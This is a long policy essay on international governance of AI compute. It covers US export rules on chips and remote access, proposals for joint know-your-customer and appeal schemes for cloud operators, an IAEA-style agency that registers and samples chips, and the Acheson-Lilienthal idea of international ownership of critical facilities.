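In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which used US authority over both chips and operators to decide how much AI compute each country could have. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland, faced a cap.

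The cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per country for the years 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one company did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company based in a capped country could also apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met American security standards.

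Trusted operators from the United States and its close partners could build in capped countries without using up the cap, but the rule limited where they could put their chips. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and the partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American operator with a million chips could have placed up to 70,000 in a single capped country, more than that country's whole cap. Renting from an American company would often have been the easiest way for a capped country to get more compute.

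The United States alone decided which group each country was in. The rule put ten members of the European Union among the close partners and capped the other 17, although all 27 share a single market. The European Commission objected as soon as the rule came out. A capped country could improve its position by accepting US conditions, but it had no body to appeal to.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The protests show that countries without a vote could still have some influence, at least when American chipmakers wanted to sell to them. A poor country that was unlikely to order many chips would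 have had less help from Nvidia.

### Bilateral deals and Pax Silica

The administration then negotiated with important buyers one at a time. In November 2025 it authorised G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In July 2026 it let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42 and the local operations of American firms such as Amazon and xAI. The Emirates became the first Arab country in A:5, the group that American export law treats as most trusted (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

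The Commerce Department's reasons went well beyond the risk that chips would end up in China. Freifeld reported that the department cited the Emirates' part in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, their trade with the United States and their investments there, which it valued at over a trillion dollars. A country without these advantages can rarely make up for them by running its data centres carefully. Deciding on such grounds resembles the favouritism that Buchanan and Keohane criticised at the IMF, although the department did publish its reasons.

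Some of these partners belong to Pax Silica, a supply-chain pact that the United States launched in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and the Netherlands in June. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Israel, Qatar and the Emirates, signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive, and proposes five working groups on subjects such as policy frameworks and supply-chain cooperation, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). These groups could in time write common rules for cloud customers. For now, membership gives a state little protection from US export controls. The day after the declaration, Washington announced a rule requiring licences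 for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of Pax Silica's first members.

### The American rule on remote access

Members of Congress had been trying to stop Chinese companies from renting access to AI chips they could not buy. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. In June, two House members proposed the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of them, John Moolenaar, chairs the Select Committee on the CCP. He later welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

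The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and has two main parts. The first requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that are linked to work as one count together towards this threshold. The second part, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as posing a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter files reports on the shipments.

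The first part is meant to control rental, but legally it controls chips. It applies to chips already in place if the operator starts using them for such a customer. The American government can therefore regulate a Malaysian company's dealings with a Chinese client in Malaysia because of where the chips came from. Data centres that were already serving these clients have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

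Host states had no part in the decision and had to respond to it quickly. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, but its trade minister said within two days that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country received RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Singapore said it was talking to American officials about the rule's scope and "trusted access" for its companies. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

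Anyone may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. It is unclear who is accountable for the rule, because the Department of Commerce's export bureau issued it while the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

### What a joint scheme would need

A joint scheme would first need a common way to identify customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed borrowing banks' checks on their clients. Cloud companies already hold names, payment details and login locations, but *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that customers can fake much of this. It suggests that large AI customers go through the deeper checks banks use for risky clients, which include identifying their ultimate owners. The states would have to agree on what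 counts as ownership. If one government looks for a majority shareholder and another for any investor with a seat on the board, a company can pass in the first country and fail in the second.

The states would also need a shared threshold for reporting. It can be based on the chips a customer rents, as in the November rule, or on the number of operations in a training run. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the threshold for reports on foreign customers at 10²⁶ operations. Operators can calculate an upper limit on a customer's operations without looking at its code or data, by multiplying the number of chips on its bill by their peak speed and the time rented.

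A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a run between operators. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that this would be hard if the threshold is just above what current models need, because the next generation usually takes about ten times as much compute and so would need more than ten operators. This argument applies only to customers trying to reach the frontier. A customer that needs three times the threshold could evade it by using four operators, unless operators and governments compared their records.

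It is harder to tell what a customer is doing with the chips. Researchers have trained software to identify AI workloads from technical data with 95% accuracy, though in test conditions much simpler than those of a commercial cloud. Suppose a classifier with a 5% error rate checked 1,000 large workloads, ten of which broke the rules. It would flag nine or ten of the violations and about 50 permitted workloads, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. Cutting customers off automatically would be indefensible at that rate, but investigators could still use the software to decide where to look first.

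An operator with sites in ten countries would not want ten separate audits, so the states would have to accept each other's. They would then depend on the laxest auditor. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, deals with a similar problem by having governments evaluate one another and naming the countries that fall short. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a similar body for compute, but says that governments' interests would probably align less well than they do against organised crime, since some may offer light regulation to attract investment. Audits would also have to cover companies that train models in their own data centres, where no independent operator monitors them.

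The last requirement is notice and a right of appeal. Cloud companies can already ration or cut off compute, and *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends formal rules on when they may do so, with a process for appeal and corrective action. It also suggests that operators could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would share some information with Washington. The aim was to ease conflicts over privacy, but this would also give the customer's government a role in the process, which the November rule does not. However, a government might protect a company it favours or use the reports to spy on one it dislikes.

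Governments would also have to share evidence. Garekar reports that Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about servers with advanced chips, and that its home affairs ministry says American law enforcement did little to help despite repeated requests. This is one side's account, but it suggests that much cooperation is missing even between partners that want to catch the same smugglers.

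### A Brazilian customer in a Japanese data centre

Suppose a Brazilian drug-research company rents 4,000 H100s from an American operator in Osaka. Japan has authority as the host, the United States has authority over both the operator and the chips, and Brazil has none. The company uses about 63 million TPP, far above the American threshold, but the threshold does not apply because the company's headquarters and owners are Brazilian. American officials then receive a tip that a Hong Kong fund has secretly gained control of the company, and warn the operator.

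Under the present rule, the operator's safest course is to close the account immediately. The rule does not require anyone to consult Japan or Brazil, and the customer can do little except argue with the operator about its contract.

Under a joint scheme, the operator would have sent the company's ownership records to the Brazilian authorities for checking when it opened the account. The type of threshold would determine whether the operator also had to report the rental. It would report on the first day under a threshold of 12 million TPP, but might have nothing to report for nine months under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because 4,000 chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 290 days at full speed to perform that many.

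When the tip arrived, the United States could order an immediate freeze, which would stop the work but preserve the company's data and partly trained models. Within three days it would have to give its reasons to the company, Japan and Brazil. Reviewers from other member states would hear the evidence, in private if necessary, and decide within 30 days. Brazil might show that the fund owns only 30% of the company and does not control it. By then the freeze would have left up to 2.9 million chip-hours unused, worth $5.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If the government that ordered the freeze had to pay when reviewers ruled against it, it would have a reason to check its tips first.

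The arrangement is weakest if the United States loses a review and still refuses to let the company back. Japan could order the operator to restore the service, but the operator would then have to break either American or Japanese law. European companies faced the same kind of conflict in 2018, when EU law forbade them to comply with the renewed American sanctions on Iran. Many left Iran anyway because they needed the American market. The reviewers' decision would therefore need legal force in the United States, for example through a standing licence for every customer they clear. Washington could withdraw that licence, as it can withdraw the exemptions for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, but it would have to do so openly and for every member at once.

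### Sovereign clouds and imported chips

Many governments would rather have their own clouds than a say in how American companies run theirs. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). The proposal includes four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies use. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large American cloud companies, called it discriminatory (Peters, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, 2026). *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues that it will more likely preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as an information security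 problem.

A sovereign cloud removes only one of the three sources of authority. A French operator in France does not have to obey an American order to close an account, but its chips still come from Nvidia, and the November rule applies to it as it does to Amazon. In Malaysia or Brazil, the rule puts sovereign clouds at a disadvantage, because local operators need a licence for their chips while American operators are exempt.

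Owning the cloud still gives the host government months or years to negotiate, because a ban on new chips takes effect slowly. This also makes common rules less attractive to it, as *Governing Through the Cloud* expects of countries that build their own capacity. To address this, the study proposes a club whose members supply advanced chips only to countries that oversee their clouds properly. Countries with sovereign clouds would then have to accept the common rules to get new chips, and unless they had helped write those rules, they would be in much the same position as the capped countries under the AI Diffusion Rule.

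## An international agency that inspects and licenses

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Brazil, which has no vote among the chip suppliers, sat on the agency's 35-member board in 2025–26. Public figures often call for something like the IAEA for AI. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argued that the world had governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and should now do the same for AI. The day before it was published, AFP reported a similar call in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

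The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, but it does not license nuclear trade. A country that wants to buy a reactor or enriched uranium needs permission from the supplier's government, and the agency has no say in the decision. An agency modeled on the IAEA that also decided who could have AI chips would be considerably more powerful than the IAEA.

### Declarations, accounts and inspections

The IAEA was founded in 1957. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), an earlier United Nations commission had spent six almost fruitless years debating what inspectors could enter and measure. The commission never agreed on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants.

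Every member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty except the five recognised nuclear powers must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. The operator of each plant records what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors count the fuel rods and containers, measure their contents and compare the results with the records, a method that Nuclear Engineering International calls the agency's basic verification measure. Between visits, seals show whether anybody has opened a container, and cameras film the places where material could leave. The agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

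The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the stock that inspectors find. This check works well for fuel rods, but a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid can measure it only approximately. If such a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year with an error of 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors at these plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

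### Who decides that a country has broken the rules

Inspectors report a suspected breach to the agency's director general, who reports it to the Board of Governors. If the board finds that a breach occurred, it calls on the country to remedy it and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the country still does not comply, the board may suspend or end the agency's assistance, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. This penalty is mild for a government that does not want the assistance. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them.

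No governor on the board has a veto, and a simple majority is enough to find a country in breach. The conference of all members elects 22 of the 35 governors for two-year terms. The outgoing board designates the other 13 each year, choosing mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

Iran's case shows how much time can pass between these steps. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, followed by the United States. The board referred the breach to the Security Council 15 months later, in a separate resolution that passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, and inspectors had been unable to visit key sites since the attacks (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia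 and China voted against the referral, and either can veto new sanctions in the Security Council.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors who visited its declared sites in the 1980s found no material missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they knew well, but in buildings that Iraq had not declared, so checking the declared material could not have revealed it.

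The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by confirming that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept the protocol must also declare activities such as mining uranium and making centrifuge parts. They must open any building on a nuclear site at a day's notice or less, and let inspectors take samples that can reveal undeclared work. The agency now has to verify that a declaration is complete as well as correct, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020).

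But the protocol is optional. For 45 countries without it, the agency could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace. In 2024 the agency drew no conclusion about 15 countries, because they still had an outdated form of agreement for states with little nuclear material (Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

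Al Ramiah and colleagues call the IAEA a "vital role model" for governing compute and cite its discoveries in North Korea and Iran. The North Korean case supports their view, since inspectors' own samples contradicted the country's declaration, although American satellite pictures also helped. But in Iran, an exile group revealed the hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before inspectors had seen it. From this record, the agency seems good at checking declarations and following up tips, but less good at finding hidden sites without outside help.

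### How chips differ from uranium

Finished chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder. Each can carry a unique serial number, and only a few factories make the ones an agency would need to track. Chips still in production are harder to count. Suppose a silicon wafer holds 60 large AI processors, of which 75% work. If the manufacturer reports that only 70% do, three working chips per wafer go unrecorded, or 30,000 for every 10,000 wafers. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the testing and see the failed chips destroyed.

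Training an AI model leaves no residue like the particles scattered by uranium enrichment, which inspectors can collect on a cloth long afterwards. A data centre draws a lot of electricity during a training run, but it may draw as much while doing permitted work.

A forbidden training run can also be very short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at half their peak speed, could perform that many in under six hours. The IAEA made 2,262 inspections in the year to June 2022 and has over 700 declared facilities to cover, so a typical facility might be inspected about three times a year. At that rate, inspectors could confirm that a data centre's chips were still in place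 but would almost certainly miss the run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible now, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The draft treaty would therefore combine inspectors with permanent cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched.

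The amount of computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. The draft treaty cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to rule out the same models. The drafters want to stop the decline by banning research into more efficient training. This would give the agency a say over what scientists may study, a power the IAEA does not have over physicists.

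The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, doubts that anyone can govern AI globally. He told RIA Novosti that algorithms are too complex for anyone to track what is happening in Russia, China and the United States together (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He would prefer to agree minimum guarantees with the leading companies. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy also thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely, because the spread of the technology is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Both objections apply more to software than to chips. An agency could count chips without understanding any algorithms, but it would need some understanding of them to judge what the chips were doing.

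### Five designs for an agency

Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. The one closest to the IAEA, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The other three would build scientific consensus, widen access to AI and carry out safety research. Keeping these tasks separate would benefit buyers, because the body that shared out access would not also investigate them.

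Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organization certify governments instead of companies. Its auditors would check whether a country's regulator enforced the agreed standards for civilian AI. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The agency could be small, since it would not have to inspect every data centre itself. But AI now contributes to so many products that the import ban would come close to a general embargo. Members might impose that on a small country, but imposing it on China or the United States would be very costly. The scheme also would not cover military AI.

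Cullen O'Keefe modeled his 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace," on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate advanced AI at home and use their control of chips and cloud services to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. They would also promise to share the benefits of advanced AI with other countries, but buyers would have no vote.

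*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with the same institutes and government summits, then building up to an International AI Agency that sets safeguard standards and conducts inspections. It treats inspections as a distant goal, noting that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

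| | Members | Main powers | Compute threshold | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | States generally | Set standards, possibly monitor | None fixed | Left open |
| Trager and colleagues | States that pass certification | Certify national regulators | None fixed | Loss of trade with members |
| O'Keefe | United States and democratic allies | Regulate at home, control chip supply | None fixed | Loss of chips and cloud access |
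| Safety-institute treaty | States that sign | Audit developers, pause development | Audits above a set level | A pause |
| Draft treaty | All states, led by the United States and China | Register chips, approve transfers and training | Approval above 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ | Sanctions, loss of hardware, in the last resort force |

Only the draft treaty sets out voting rules in detail. The United States and China each have a veto on its executive council and a separate veto over individual training runs. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. If each inspector had a 20% chance of mistakenly refusing a harmless developer, and they judged independently, the developer would have a 36% chance of being refused, compared with 20% if only one inspector's approval were needed. The agency can exempt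 safe uses such as medical technology, but either country can veto the exemption.

The low threshold would put many more people under the agency's oversight than a rule for only the largest developers. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This would cover many universities and small companies.

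### A chip from factory to breach

Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip for a research company's data centre in Norway. Norway has joined the draft treaty, and Taiwan takes part under a special arrangement. Inspectors at the factory record the chip's serial number when it passes its tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests supporting this step with cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. Each company that handles the chip then documents when it received the chip, where it stored it and who it passed it to.

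The agency must receive at least 14 days' notice of the shipment to Norway and approve it. It can send inspectors to watch. When the chip arrives, Norway records the chip's type, location, serial number and network connections in a register, and updates the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip stays on the register until the agency certifies its destruction. Otherwise an operator could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

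With the register alone, chips that disappeared the day after an update might not show up as missing for 90 days, long enough for just 257 H100s running at half speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore also requires approval of every transfer and continuous monitoring of the site.

If an inspector finds an empty slot where the chip should be, any member may raise the matter with Norway, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The explanation may be innocent, such as an unrecorded repair. If it is unconvincing, the executive council can order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. It can also order a challenge inspection of a suspected hiding place, which Norway must open within 24 hours. A country faces at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

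The draft treaty's council needs consensus to approve an inspection and to find a violation. If the suspected site were in the United States or China, the accused government could block both. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing. The draft treaty relies partly on American and Chinese intelligence to make up for its council's weakness, but intelligence gives neither country the right to enter the other's data centres.

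### How many chips to check

An inspector who visits a data centre with 100,000 chips does not have time to examine them all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. Inspectors could use the same method to test whether chips on the register are present.

If a fraction *p* of the chips are missing or misused, one random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all find nothing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

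*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need at least 299 checks. The size of the site makes little difference. If inspectors never check the same chip twice, they need 294 checks at a site with 10,000 chips and 258 at a site with 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every missing or misused chip they check, that the misuse is happening during the inspection, and that the operator can't predict which chips the inspector will choose. It also assumes that 1% is the right amount to look for, although a cheat may need far fewer chips.

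| Situation | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% missing, every check reliable | 299 |
| 1% missing, inspectors overlook one case in five | 373 |
| 1% misused, but only a tenth of the time | 2,995 |
| 0.1% missing, every check reliable | 2,995 |
| 257 missing out of a million, every check reliable | about 11,600 |

Checking whole racks is faster but can be much less effective. If a site has 139 racks of 72 chips each, and two racks have been emptied, five randomly chosen racks contain 360 places to check, more than the 299 in the formula, but have only a 7% chance of including an empty rack. Cheats are likely to remove chips a rack at a time, so inspectors should at least look briefly at every rack before sampling chips within them.

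Honest mistakes can cause false alarms. If an operator has the wrong serial number on record for 0.5% of its chips, checking 299 chips will turn up at least one error 78% of the time. A single discrepancy therefore cannot count as a breach, and inspectors need time to trace the chip before anyone considers sanctions.

None of this helps find undeclared sites. Inspectors choose their sample from the register, so they cannot select a chip that isn't on it, whether they check 299 chips or every one. The Iraqi programme escaped inspectors for the same reason. Counting chips at the factory helps, because the number produced should equal the number on the register plus the number destroyed, but it cannot account for chips made before the agency existed. Governments would have to search sales records, electricity data and satellite images to find those.

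The drafters think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The 257 chips that could perform a forbidden run in 90 days fall between the last two figures, where detection is doubtful. The draft treaty would therefore protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. CoCom learned of the Toshiba sale from an employee's tip, and the staff of a secret data centre would likewise know about it long before satellites could detect it.

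### An agency with too much power

An agency that did all this successfully would know where nearly every large group of AI chips was and could shut any of them down. Whoever controlled it would have more power to deny access to computing than the US, Dutch or Taiwanese government has on its own today. Smaller states, which several governments can now refuse, might instead depend on a single authority that nobody could avoid.

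The draft treaty acknowledges that governments could abuse its monitoring for authoritarian ends. Its drafters argue that having no agreement could concentrate power far more, by leaving between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. People who doubt that superintelligence is near will give this argument little weight. Even if it is right, a less powerful agency might prevent the same outcome.

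The largest states can dominate an agency without seizing it, by writing rules that guarantee them power. When twelve countries negotiated the IAEA's statute in 1956, an American draft reserved ten of 16 board seats for the main suppliers of technology and nuclear material. According to Mayhew, Burma warned of a "monopoly", and India said that domination by the advanced countries could produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, a leading producer of uranium, believed it had a right to a seat. The negotiators settled on a larger board with more regional balance but kept seats for advanced countries. An amendment adopted in 1999 to expand the board had still not come into force in 2026.

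Such seats are hard to take away. In June 2026 the European Union called it "unacceptable" that Russia held a designated seat while violating another member's territory, but it took note of the designation and acknowledged its basis in the statute, which awards these seats for technical advancement (EEAS, 2026). A compute agency that reserved places for the leading chip states could face the same problem if one of them abused its power.

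The head of an agency may also depend on powerful members for their next job. Grossi is running for UN secretary-general, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto him. Iran has accused him of partisanship, and observers see his programme for reforming the UN as favourable to President Trump, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). A director who is seeking such a post has a reason to avoid offending the governments that could block it, and countries under inspection have a reason to suspect this, though none of it proves that Grossi's ambition has affected an inspection. A single long term, followed by several years' exclusion from other UN posts, would remove much of the problem. The draft treaty instead gives its director-general a four-year term, renewable once, and lets the council dismiss the director-general at any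 time.

Inspections can also serve as cover for spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that United States intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Under the draft treaty, the agency would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China. This would include details of other members' data centres and training runs, so those members would be giving two foreign intelligence services information about their AI industries.

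A narrow mandate would limit the damage a government could do by capturing the agency. If the agency only counted chips and published discrepancies, that government could falsify a report or steal secrets but could not cut off a buyer. Such an agency would also not help a Brazilian company whose licence Washington had refused. The draft treaty's stated target is only superintelligence, but it presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits has that aim, so changing the limits also changes the mandate.

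Dividing the work among separate bodies is another safeguard. The IAEA's inspectors establish the facts, its board judges them and the Security Council decides on sanctions, so a government would have to influence all three to punish a country unfairly. This division also slows decisions, as it did over Iran. Under the draft treaty, a single council appoints the director-general, sets the budget, approves challenge inspections, judges disputes and reviews any use of force, and the council's members fund the agency. Adding a separate panel to judge violations, with no vote for the accused state, would require only a modest change to the text, but the United States and China would probably resist it.

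Buyers also need an independent review of decisions against them. The Security Council used to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists without a hearing. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, partly because he had no chance to answer the evidence. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year to hear requests from people on its al-Qaida list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member takes the case to the full council.

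A compute agency could adopt a similar rule, under which a refused buyer that won its appeal would get its chips unless every council member objected. Reviewers' mistakes would then be serious, because requiring unanimity to deny supply can let many dangerous buyers through. The agency might limit this risk by showing reviewers secret evidence withheld from the buyer, although this would make it harder for the buyer to respond to the case against it.

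Expiry dates would make the agency's supporters justify its powers periodically. The draft treaty limits emergency changes to 30 days unless the council approves them, but the treaty itself has no end date, and the council can amend it without the other members' consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A compute treaty could let the licensing power lapse after five years unless most suppliers and most buyers voted to renew it. Inspectors would keep counting chips even if the power lapsed. A government that expected the lapse might build data centres in advance, but the inspectors would at least see the chips arriving.

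## Joint ownership of critical facilities

Inspection and licensing leave factories and data centres with their present owners. In March 1946 a group of American advisers concluded that such inspection could not control atomic energy, and proposed that an international body own the dangerous plants. Governments never adopted the plan, but some have since jointly owned uranium plants and satellites, with mixed results for the smaller partners.

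### An international owner for atomic plants

Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, led the work with David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, first studied how inspectors might enforce a ban on atomic weapons, and agreed unanimously that inspection alone would fail. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives national rivalry as the main reason. Making fuel for a power station involves much of the same work as making it for a bomb, so a country with its own plants could never fully convince its neighbours that it would keep its promise not to build weapons. Their suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

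There were also practical objections. Guarding a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. They would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for methods they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that able scientists would accept such dreary work. This was too pessimistic, since the IAEA later found capable staff. But Iran's enrichment plants have caused the kind of suspicion the consultants expected.

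*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every large reactor and enrichment plant. Countries could run safer reactors under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority, which would first treat it to make it useless for bombs. Contrary to the report, such treatment is not possible. The Authority's scientists would do most of the inspecting as part of their research and engineering work, which would make the jobs more attractive and keep the inspectors up to date.

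Ownership would also make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its operator intends. The same rule for AI would make every large data centre outside the authority illegal. Inspectors could easily apply this rule, but it would disrupt far more than the 1946 plan would have. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that atomic energy was then of uncertain economic value and in use at only a few sites. Businesses around the world, by contrast, already depend on AI.

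*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the country where it stood, since any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The Authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If one government seized those on its territory, others could take over those on theirs. The seizure would alert everybody, and according to the report the offender would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war.

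Other countries would have much less warning of a seized data centre than of a seized plant of the kind considered in 1946. If an international project kept a million H100s in one country and that country's government took them, the chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 23 days at half speed, and any finished model stored there would be usable at once. A chip factory is more like the 1946 plants. Turning a blank wafer into advanced chips takes around three months, and output would fall once foreign suppliers stopped sending parts, chemicals and engineers. Spreading facilities among countries therefore protects chipmaking better than it protects data centres.

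### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations such as seizing one of the authority's plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

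Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and his plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call the early survey a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan, having given up little itself. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Washington was asking Moscow to show its only two cards before Washington decided whether to go on with the game. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had been open about a similar advantage. The existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, and the report told American readers that "we shall be in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed.

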